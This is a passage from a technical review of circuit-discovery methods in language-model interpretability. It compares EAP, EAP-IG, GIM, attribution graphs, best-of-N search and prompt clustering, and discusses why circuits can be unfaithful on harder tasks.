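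Some poor scores come from the search method. One competing team first discarded edges whose effects changed sign between samples of prompts, then chose the circuit by solving an optimisation problem. Its distance on MCQA was 0.07 for Gemma but 0.45 for Llama, where plain EAP scored 0.09. Another team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its distance on IOI was 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.57 for Qwen. Someone who tried only that method might have concluded that Qwen has no compact circuit for IOI, but EAP-IG found circuits with a distance of 0.01 or 0.02.

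#### When a higher score is not a closer match

The benchmark's other measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, and higher counts as better. With EAP-IG-inputs, Llama scored 2.08 on IOI, 0.99 on arithmetic, 1.05 on MCQA, 1.04 on ARC-Easy and 0.98 on ARC-Challenge. The IOI score means that the circuits favored the right name about twice as strongly as the model did. This can happen because searches for CPR rank edges by their signed effects and can leave out the ones that work against the right answer. The lower scores on the other tasks therefore reflect less overshoot, not a worse match to the model.

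The same caution applies to improved search methods. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents GIM, a search method designed to find connections that the gradients used by EAP can miss. If a head attends equally to two positions that carry the same information, lowering its attention to one raises its attention to the other. The output hardly changes, so the gradient is close to zero and both connections look unimportant. GIM recomputes the attention weights in a flatter form during the backward pass, so the search can detect these connections.

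On Llama, GIM raised the CPR for ARC-Challenge from 0.98 to 1.65 and for ARC-Easy from 1.04 to 1.39. Edin and colleagues describe the improvement as especially large on tasks that need reasoning in several steps, "such as Arithmetic and ARC". Their results only partly support this, because the CPR for arithmetic rose only from 0.99 to 1.09, while the CPR for MCQA in Qwen more than doubled. On CMD, GIM was comparable to EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. That is useful for finding the parts of a model that help with science questions, but it doesn't bring the circuits' behavior closer to the model's.

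*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a method called MAttr had the highest CPR on the benchmark. The researchers split each method's CPR into the part up to a faithfulness of 1 and the part above it, and found that most of MAttr's lead came from the part above 1. On the paper's own set of tasks, MAttr again had the highest CPR but also the worst CMD.

#### Agreement on single answers

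Counting answers avoids the problem of overshoot. The table shows how often circuits matched the model's correct answers in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

| Task and model | Circuit | Possible answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 402 edges (about 1%) | 2 | 91.5% |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 2B | 1% of edges | 4 | 80.3% |
| Docstring, four-layer model | 129 edges | 14 | 71.7% |

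In all three tests, the edges outside the circuit carried activations from corrupted prompts. Agreement was lower on ARC-Challenge than on IOI, but random guessing would agree only a quarter of the time on ARC-Challenge, compared with half of the time on IOI. Agreement was lowest on the docstring task, the sort of uniform, templated problem that researchers chose because it was easy to study. The models and search methods also differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of difficulty, but it does show that an easy task can have a less faithful circuit than a hard one.

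The Gemma circuit reproduced only 54.4% of the model's mistakes on ARC-Challenge, even though Gemma got 38% of the search prompts wrong. A shortage of mistakes in the search data therefore cannot be the whole reason circuits miss them.

An ARC circuit may also not need to contain much of the science. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's "symbol" counterfactuals as their corrupted prompts for ARC. If these change only the letters that label the options, as the name suggests, the clean and corrupted prompts contain the same question. The ablated edges would then still carry everything about the question, just as the ablated edge in X-Proportion still carried the order of the positions. A circuit could score well by carrying the right letter to the output, without including the parts of the model that recall the science.

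### Tracing single prompts in a larger model

Anthropic has studied less restricted prompts with attribution graphs, each of which explains a model's output on one prompt. The researchers replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate those layers using units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs, which makes it easier to interpret. Features are nodes in the graph, and an edge shows how much one feature contributed to a later one. The graph also has error nodes, which represent what the features fail to capture. These affect the output but have no interpretation.

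The researchers recorded each attention head's attention pattern on the prompt and treated it as fixed, which kept the edges simple. The graphs therefore showed what information moved between positions but not why a head attended to one position rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this missing information made the graphs useless for many prompts.

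The simplest example is a text about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" straight to the output, which showed that the model had copied the name but not how it selected that word.

#### Explaining where a head looks

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by breaking down the score that decides how strongly a head attends. That score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one doing the looking (the query) and the one it looks at (the key). They write each of the two as a sum of features, this time from sparse autoencoders. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the two streams and $W$ is the head's weight matrix, then

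$$x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, f_i^{\top} W g_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are feature directions at the query and the key, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are how active those features are. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the researchers can list the pairs by size.

They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. Information can travel between features many layers apart through a huge number of chains of heads, so the researchers place features in the residual stream at every layer. No edge then spans more than one layer of heads. With this choice, however, the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt in question.

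In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads combined two rules of thumb, attending to any name and to the name of an aunt or uncle in particular. To test this, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" when computing those heads' attention scores, and Claude suggested common aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all the heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on less than half as many.

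#### What remains unexplained

In another example, which has the same format as the ARC questions, Claude had to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The important heads attended to the option that carried "correct answer" features. Suppressing those features on 1945 and adding them to another option could change which letter Claude chose.

This explains how Claude gets from a correct option to its letter, but not how it recognises that 1945 is correct. The graph suggested that features for 1945 and for the end of the war both played a part. Error nodes hid the inputs from other positions, so the researchers could not read the earlier part of the graph, which contains most of the historical knowledge the question tests.

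The improved graphs also suggested that Claude checks sums in a surprising way. When it was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, some heads responded to the difference of five between 18 and 23, and checked whether the number being added was 5. Claude did not seem to work out the sum and compare it with 23. The same heads also helped it judge whether a banana is yellow. Studying the circuit that produces sums might therefore reveal little about how a model checks them, although both tasks look like addition to a person.

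Interventions on particular steps in a handful of examples support these accounts. They are good evidence for those steps but are not comparable to a faithfulness score, because nobody ran the graph alone to see how much of Claude's behaviour it reproduced. The method also cannot automatically find the features that stop a head from attending elsewhere, so researchers still have to look for those by hand.

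### Answers longer than one token

All these experiments explain the choice of a single next token, partly by design. Rai, Moran and colleagues stopped at four parentheses because the tokenizers split longer runs into several tokens. Zhang and colleagues ran subtraction only on Llama because Gemma and Qwen write numbers one digit at a time. ARC's science questions are multiple choice, so each answer is a single letter.

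The standard test does not extend easily to longer answers. It compares the logits of a right and a wrong token at one position, but in a longer answer each token depends on the ones before it. If a circuit's first digit differed from the model's, the two would then be continuing different texts. Researchers could avoid this by giving both the same text and scoring one token at a time. They would learn whether the circuit matches the model at each step, but not whether it could produce a whole solution or program by itself.

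## Possible causes of low faithfulness on harder tasks

Some harder tasks have less faithful or much larger circuits, although faithfulness does not fall steadily as tasks get harder. One possible reason is that the search misses a good circuit, perhaps because it scores edges one at a time or ignores where in the prompt they matter. Small losses may also build up over a long computation. The model may spread the computation so widely that no small circuit exists. A dataset may also mix prompts that the model handles by different mechanisms, so that one circuit suits none of them well.

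### Errors in the search

If the search causes the low faithfulness, a better search should find a more faithful circuit of the same size in the same model. Wu and Barez tested this in *Query Circuits*, where they looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt.

The first experiment used circuits of 1,000 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small. The circuits EAP-IG found for single prompts recovered, on average, less than 50% of the model's behaviour on those prompts. The circuit it found by averaging edge scores over many prompts recovered about 65% of the model's behaviour on the dataset. Errors that cancel out may raise the second figure, but the result is still odd, because a circuit for one prompt only has to fit that prompt.

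Wu and Barez partly blame noise in the gradients. An edge that carries irrelevant information can get a high score on one prompt by chance, and averaging over prompts reduces the effect of such errors. This fits the finding by Méloux and colleagues that EAP's estimates of an edge's effect vary more between prompts than the exact effects do.

The problem was much worse on exam questions. On MMLU's astronomy questions, EAP-IG's circuits did better than randomly chosen edges only once they included about 100,000 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's 386,713 edges (25.9%). Using more steps to average the gradients did not help. Either the model needs that many edges to answer a question, or EAP-IG selected the wrong ones.

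To find out which, Wu and Barez used a method they call best-of-N sampling:

1. GPT-4o writes nine paraphrases of the question.
2. EAP-IG scores every edge ten times, once on the original question and once on each paraphrase.
3. Each set of scores gives one circuit, made of its highest-ranked edges. All ten circuits have the same number of edges.
4. The researchers run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one with the highest Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), the capped score on which 1 is a perfect match.

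For sums and products, they reordered the numbers instead of paraphrasing. For IOI, they used nine other prompts from the dataset, which have the same form but different words.

The method relies on the ten sets of scores being similar but not identical. Each set roughly separates important edges from trivial ones, but small differences change which edges are selected, and one of the ten selections may happen to work. Hanna and colleagues had already found that circuits with mostly the same components can differ in faithfulness.

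With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, the best of the ten circuits had an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU questions. The ordinary search needed about 200,000 edges (51.7%) to do as well. Averaging the ten sets of scores was no better than using the original question alone. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best-of-N circuits reached 0.4 with 0.3% of the edges, while the ordinary search did not reach 0.4 even with 300,000 edges.

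Wu and Barez's circuits also had to do more than the MIB benchmark's circuits for science questions, which mainly have to match the options' labels. They replaced the whole question in the corrupted prompt with "Which is the most possible answer?" and kept the options unchanged, so their circuits had to carry the information in the question.

An average NDF of 0.6 could mean that the circuits recover 60% of the behaviour on every question, or that six circuits in ten are perfect and the other four score 0.

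### Whether picking the best of ten inflates the score

Wu and Barez choose the winning circuit by its score on a question and then report that same score, so adding candidates can never lower it. Suppose a poor circuit has a 10% chance of matching the model on one question by luck. With ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one matches is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The real candidates share many edges, so they are not independent and the effect should be smaller, but it still raises the score.

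As a control, the researchers drew ten random circuits for each question and kept the best. Its NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so selection among random circuits cannot produce a score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges. However, the candidates from EAP-IG already contain many relevant edges, and their scores may vary more, in which case selecting the best one would raise the score more.

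Two other controls are closer to the real method. One added random noise to the original question's edge scores, and the other swapped 10% or 30% of the original circuit's edges for random ones. Both produced some small, faithful circuits for astronomy questions, although paraphrases worked better. Some of the improvement therefore comes from just trying several variants. That could mean the ordinary search misses a good circuit by only a few edges, or that some variants match by luck.

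The best evidence against luck comes from a simpler task, the prompts about gender stereotypes. For 32 of these prompts, Wu and Barez compared the best and worst of ten circuits. Turning off the gender-related features found in the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuits. Wu and Barez had not used this measurement to choose the circuits, so a lucky NDF score would not explain the difference.

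They did not run a similar check on MMLU, which could involve choosing a circuit on the original question and then scoring it on paraphrases not used in the search. Without this check, 0.6 is probably too high an estimate, but the random circuits score so much lower that search error is still the most likely reason for the 25.9% figure. The highest-scoring candidate may also not be the best one, since Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are sometimes higher for the worse of two circuits.

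### Components that depend on each other

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that even perfect measurements of single components can produce a poor circuit. This can happen when two heads both copy the right name to the output and either one alone is enough.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| A only | 4 | 0 |
| B only | 4 | 0 |
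| A and B | 0 | 4 |

Removing either head alone has an effect of 0, but removing both destroys the behaviour, an effect of 4. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction between two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects. For these two heads, the same definition gives an interaction of 4 − (0 + 0) = 4.

When either of two heads is enough for a task, a method that scores heads by their individual effects ranks both low and leaves them out, so the circuit fails. ACDC removes components one after another. It drops the first head because removing it changes nothing, but keeps the second, which is now essential. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete because it lacks the first head.

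Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In their analysis, gradient estimates such as EAP find none of its edges, while ACDC finds some. Running the test in the other direction detects both heads, because restoring either A or B alone on the corrupted prompt raises the logit difference from 0 to 4. But that direction misses AND gates, in which two heads are both necessary, because restoring only one has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two directions.

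Checking every combination is not feasible. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, and interactions can involve three or more edges.

If interactions are a major cause of low faithfulness, a search that tests sets of components should do clearly better than one that measures each component exactly. *Slaying the Hydra* compares the two on five tasks in three models, using attention heads only. Its new method learns which sets of heads do the most damage when removed together. The faithfulness score averages over circuit sizes, gives more weight to small circuits and does not reward overshoot.

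| Search method | Average faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.48 |
| EAP | 0.53 |
| Exact effect of each head alone | 0.59 |
| Sets of heads, one setting per model | 0.59 |
| Sets of heads, settings tuned for each task | 0.61 |

All five rank heads by signed scores or by the learned ranking. Replacing gradients with exact measurements helped more than testing sets of heads did, so gradient error looks like the larger problem on these tasks. However, the tasks are fairly simple and include IOI and two-digit addition. The new method is also designed to find heads whose removal matters rather than heads that are enough on their own, which may limit its faithfulness scores.

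Interactions could matter more on natural questions. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each from a clean run, and again by the effect of restoring each in a corrupted run. The two rankings differ only because of interactions. For subject-verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For IOI with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, it was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

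Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved a bound that helps to explain this. The interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the change of prompt alters the head's output, how much it alters the signals that bypass the head, and the curvature of the rest of the model's response. Replacing a whole exam question should make the first two large, so large interactions are plausible on MMLU, but they did not measure interactions there.

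### Backup heads and heads that suppress the answer

Both problems occur in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three name mover heads lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

Backup heads can make the main heads look unimportant. In *Slaying the Hydra*, removing the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When some later heads were held at their normal outputs so that they could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

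Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in one name mover head. Restoring it alone in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Removing it alone from a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. By contrast, all nine heads that detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 when removed, but only one did when restored, because the corrupted prompt had no repeated name for the rest of the model to use.

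Backup heads do less harm in the faithfulness test than in the search for the circuit. If the circuit contains the main heads, they can still perform the task while the test ablates the backups. But the search may rank the main heads too low and leave them out. Adding the backups mainly makes a circuit more complete. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, adding them reduced a measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

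Compensation also occurs outside IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that when one head in Pythia-1B was ablated on a million tokens of ordinary text, later heads often made up for part of the loss, but rarely all of it. Compensation therefore probably affects circuit searches on harder tasks too, but the experiment does not show that the problem gets worse with difficulty.

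Leaving out heads that suppress the answer, such as the negative name movers, causes scores above 1, so it doesn't explain low scores. *Beyond Patching* warns that EAP-IG can omit these heads when it uses the KL divergence to score edges, because that measure doesn't distinguish edges that help the right answer from edges that hurt it.

These heads also help compensate when the name movers are removed. They suppress a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress without the name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this compensation to two such heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of the two even began to help the right answer, and that both did only half as much harm when one particular S-inhibition head was missing.

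The same dependence appears between the IOI circuit and the heads outside it. Ablating all the outside heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so a single importance score for each head cannot describe both results.

### Token positions

Many automated searches ignore token positions, so the circuits they find include an edge at every position in the prompt or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that can result when a search adds up an edge's scores over all positions.

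Summing an edge's scores across positions can misrepresent its importance in two ways. The first is cancellation, where an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of 0 and looks useless. The second is overestimation, where an edge with a small effect at many positions outranks an edge with a large effect at one. For example, an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions has a total of 3 and outranks an edge that scores 2 and 0, even though the second edge has the largest single effect.

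To measure the effect of cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges for IOI with and without it. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made with the same method from different samples of prompts. The figures for overestimation were almost the same. Cancellation can happen within one prompt, so it may also affect searches like those of Wu and Barez.

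Position-aware edge attribution patching gives each edge a separate score at each position. It also scores the connections through which an attention head moves information from one position to another. Scoring by position is simple when every prompt has the same structure, but in most datasets the fifth token of one prompt does not correspond to the fifth token of the next.

For such datasets, the researchers divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject of the sentence, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another count as the same position. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can choose and apply the labels. It did better when the researchers told it which tokens most influenced the target model, and the resulting circuits were then about as faithful as those based on labels chosen by people.

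Haklay and colleagues tested the method in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on IOI, greater-than and Winobias, a set of sentences that reveal gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns. Position-aware circuits matched the model's answer at much smaller sizes, and on greater-than they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges.

Part of that reduction in size comes from the counting method, which counts an edge once for each position at which the circuit keeps it. In a 15-token prompt, an edge that matters at one position therefore adds 1 to the size of a position-aware circuit but 15 to the size of an ordinary one. Position-aware circuits are still more precise, because they show where each edge matters.

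If ignoring positions were a main cause of low faithfulness on harder tasks, accounting for them should help most on long and varied prompts. Winobias is closer to such prompts, but its sentences still come from 33 templates. The method also needs the same spans in the same order in every prompt, which would be hard to arrange for a broad set of exam questions.

### Losses that build up over several steps

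A circuit might reproduce each step of a computation well and still do badly overall, because the losses compound. For example, if each step keeps 90% of the signal it receives and nothing later repairs the loss, about 59% ($0.9^5$) is left after five steps and about 35% after ten. To keep 90% over five steps, each step would have to keep about 98%.

This result comes from arithmetic rather than measurement, and a real model may behave differently. A later component's output may depend only on which of two signals is stronger, in which case it can produce a full-strength output from a weakened input. The MIB results also give the idea little support, since Llama's circuits for arithmetic were more faithful than its circuits for picking a colour from a list.

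Researchers have designed more direct tests for transcoders, the separate networks that imitate a model's MLP layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets out three ways to run them:

- Replace all the MLPs, but give each replacement the input it would get in the original model.
- Replace all the MLPs and let each replacement receive the errors of the earlier ones.
- Replace one MLP at a time.

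If every replacement were perfect, the three would give similar results. A large gap between the first two would show that errors build up.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that the size of the error at each layer does not determine the total error. It compares transcoders with versions of the original MLPs that use only some of their neurons. The transcoders reproduced each layer's output about as well as some of these versions. But when every layer was replaced, predictions made with transcoders were substantially further from the model's than those made with any neuron-based version. The kind of error seems to matter as well as its size, and assuming a fixed 10% loss per step ignores this.

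*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, also warns that small errors can compound over 16 layers and four rounds of image generation. It therefore includes a test with all 32 of the model's MLPs replaced.

Both studies concern replacement networks, not circuits made of the model's own parts. To test circuits in a similar way, researchers could choose a task whose number of steps they can vary, then run the circuit once as usual and once with clean inputs restored at the start of each step. If losses build up from step to step, the difference between the two runs should grow with the number of steps.

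### Computation with no small circuit

The model might also use a large share of its edges for some behaviours, in which case no small faithful circuit would exist. The evidence for this is hard to interpret because a search can fail even when such a circuit exists.

The best-of-N results suggest that the model needs fewer than a quarter of its edges to answer many MMLU questions. But if the average NDF is 0.6, the circuits still miss a good deal, perhaps because edges spread across the rest of the model also contribute. Wu and Barez found that each extra paraphrase helped less than the one before. This may mean that small circuits cannot do much better, or just that paraphrases lead the search to similar edges.

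Testing circuits found on related prompts can detect search error with little compute. Rai and colleagues used EAP to find circuits for several versions of IOI in GPT-2 and tested each circuit on the other versions. The table shows faithfulness for circuits with 5% of the edges.

| Circuit found on | Tested on two-person prompts | Tested on three-person prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person prompts | 0.07 | −0.62 |
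| Prompts with filler text | 0.33 | −0.18 |
| Three-person prompts | −0.03 | −0.85 |

The circuit found on three-person prompts scored −0.85 on those prompts, while the other version's circuit scored 0.07 on its own, which makes the three-person version look much harder. But the circuit found on prompts with filler text did better on both versions than the circuits found for them, so the search had missed a better circuit of the same size for each, as it did for the two-item prompts. None of the three circuits is good on three-person prompts, so that task may still need more edges.

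Researchers can also test a circuit search method on small models with known circuits. On one such model, Geng and colleagues found that EAP's circuits gave the same answer as the model only 26% of the time, while EAP-IG's did so every time. A failure by EAP alone would therefore be poor evidence of dispersed computation. But a method that succeeds on these small models may still fail on trained language models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of 129 models compiled from short programs, so many of these models lack one of the main difficulties of a trained language model.

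Testing every possible circuit would show whether a small, faithful one exists, but even 40 edges allow about a trillion combinations. For larger models, the most convincing evidence of dispersion would be several unrelated searches, including ones that test sets of components, levelling off at about the same faithfulness for a given circuit size. The same searches should also have found small circuits of known quality in models with similar interactions. If a new method then found a more faithful circuit of that size, the earlier limit would have been due to the searches.

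Even then, the conclusion would apply only to the units the researchers chose. A computation that involves thousands of connections between heads and MLPs might involve far fewer connections between features.

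## Whether prompts in one task share one mechanism

When researchers search for a single circuit by averaging edge scores over a dataset, they assume that the model processes every prompt in the same way. If GPT-2 small used one mechanism for half of the IOI prompts and another for the rest, the search would still return one circuit.

When Rai and colleagues mixed mechanisms on purpose, faithfulness scores usually stayed high, even though one might expect a single circuit to suit neither half of the prompts well.

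### One circuit for two tasks

The experiment used four tasks: IOI, addition, entity binding (the prompt places objects in boxes and asks what one box contains) and sequence completion (the model continues a repeated sequence of names). For each pair of tasks, Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on each task alone and one on an equal mix of the two. Each search used 600 prompts and kept 5% of the model's edges. They then tested every circuit on 200 new prompts from each task. The table shows the EAP-IG results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

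| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, which suggests that Llama uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the mixed circuit does as well on addition as the addition circuit, and better on entity binding than the entity-binding circuit, so its scores would give a researcher no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

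The mixture is visible in the mixed circuit's edges, of which 15% occur only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains about 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores the same on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges therefore seem to add little to its score, so a second mechanism is possible.

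A circuit can score well on a task that supplied less than half of the search data. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on IOI. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the search data, the resulting circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's score, and at 40% it matched that score. The search may still miss rarer mechanisms, as may have happened with those behind GPT-2 small's mistakes on IOI.

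With EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. Plain EAP gave the same pattern in only seven of nine combinations. Its mixed circuit for addition and entity binding in Llama scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively covered only addition. A mixture can therefore go unnoticed, though it doesn't always. The experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary dataset for one task contains a mixture.

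### Transfer between variants of one task

To study ordinary tasks, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the same four. Each variant keeps the task but changes one thing, such as the number of people in an IOI prompt, the order of the names, or the names themselves ("Person X" and "Person Y" instead of "John" and "Mary"). They searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on the others that differed in the same respect. If $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$, $D_j$ the test prompts of variant $j$, and $f$ the faithfulness score, the shortfall is

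$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

This is how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the variant's own circuit on the same prompts.

Some shortfall would appear by chance, so the researchers estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random samples, with replacement, from the variant's 200 test prompts and calculated the difference between its circuit's scores on the two. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points of faithfulness, with a median of 5.6. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

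| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 136 pairs cover three models, but 101 of them come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task.

The largest effect the researchers highlight concerns an object's place in a list. Each prompt puts eight objects in eight boxes and asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on questions about the first object scored only 0.27 on questions about the last object, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on those questions. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first object's circuit's score on its own prompts, but its full table lists 0.80.) The last object's circuit did transfer to questions about the first object, scoring 1.22.

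### What a one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues suggest that a one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism contains the other, or that the two are distinct but partly overlap. The name order in IOI fits the first explanation well. The table shows scores in GPT-2 small for circuits found with EAP-IG and with exact measurements of each edge's effect.

| Search method | Circuit found on | Tested with giver first | Tested with giver second |
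|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Giver first | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| EAP-IG | Giver second | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Exact effects | Giver first | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Exact effects | Giver second | 0.54 | 0.87 |

"Giver first" prompts name the giver before the recipient, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit found on these prompts does about as well on giver-second prompts as the circuit found on giver-second prompts themselves, but the giver-second circuit recovers only about half of the behaviour on giver-first prompts. The exact measurements do not use gradients, so gradient error is unlikely to explain this asymmetry.

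Other one-way transfers are weak evidence about mechanisms. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of three objects scored 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuits for the other six list lengths scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on those prompts. The three-object circuit also fell well short on every other length. All six pairs that include it therefore count as one-way transfers, although the simplest explanation is that the search for that one circuit went badly. Every addition circuit scored at least 0.90 on the variants it was tested on, so the two one-way results for addition come from shortfalls of about three points or less.

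The criterion also treats a higher score as better. The circuit for eight-object lists therefore counts as transferring successfully to two-object lists, even though it scored 1.98 on them, nearly twice the model's own effect.

More seriously, the noise floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts, because it holds the circuit fixed. Méloux and colleagues found that a new sample of search prompts can produce a noticeably different circuit. Repeating the search on several samples of the same variant and measuring how much the scores differ would give a fairer floor.

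Rai and colleagues made this kind of comparison for edges. Circuits found on two separate halves of one variant's prompts had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. Circuits from variants with one-way transfer therefore share almost as many edges as circuits from two searches on the same variant. They also cite work in which several circuits with little overlap could each support the same task, so even a clear difference in edges would not prove a difference in mechanism.

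### The pairs that fail both ways

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their strongest evidence, because containment cannot explain them. The table includes each variant's own circuit for comparison.

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's own circuit on B | B's circuit on A | A's own circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names, letters | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
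| Llama | Names, letters | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | Names, letters | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Llama | Three people, filler text | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Llama | First object, last object | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Qwen | Third object, last object | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Qwen | Fourth object, last object | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The pair of third and last objects arguably does not belong here. The last object's circuit scored 0.96 on questions about the third object, which is closer to a perfect match than the 1.08 scored by the third object's own circuit. Two more pairs only just qualify. The shortfall from the last object to the fourth was 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3, and the shortfall from three people to filler text was 6.4 against 4.7. Both pairs might no longer qualify if the floor allowed for variation in the search.

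The change from names to letters is more convincing evidence that the mechanisms differ. Circuits transfer poorly between the two variants in both directions and in all three models, which a single unlucky search could not explain. The letter prompts end in "Person X gave a drink to Person", so the answer always follows the word "Person", a cue that ordinary names lack. Still, circuits found on one variant recovered more than half of the behaviour on the other, so the variants probably share a good part of their mechanism.

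### Grouping prompts before the search

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, divides the prompts into groups before searching for circuits. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score, and record only which edges are in the set.
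3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Sort the prompts into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.
5. Search for one circuit in each cluster.

The method uses no information about which task or variant a prompt belongs to. As a control, the researchers randomly split the same prompts into groups of the same sizes and searched for circuits in those groups.

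On datasets that mixed different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. Each cluster's circuit generally did well on that task and poorly on the others, while circuits from the random groups did about equally well on all the tasks.

Within a single task, the automatic rule for choosing the number of clusters gave a median of ten for datasets with two or three variants, so the researchers used the true number of variants instead. The results therefore show how well the clustering can work when the number of groups is already known.

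For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, the clusters mostly matched the variants. All the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts were in clusters dominated by one variant. In four of these pairs, the clusters' circuits also divided clearly, with different circuits covering different variants. The random groups produced a division in two of the seven, so this part of the clusters' advantage is based on very few cases. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those of the random groups.

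A clean split between clusters is also weak evidence of different mechanisms. In Llama, sums written in symbols ("10 + 50 =") and sums written in words went into separate clusters, although a circuit found on either form scored at least 0.90 on the other. The edge scores may reflect wording differences that hardly affect how the model reaches the answer. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, not as discovered mechanisms.

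### Templates in subject-verb agreement

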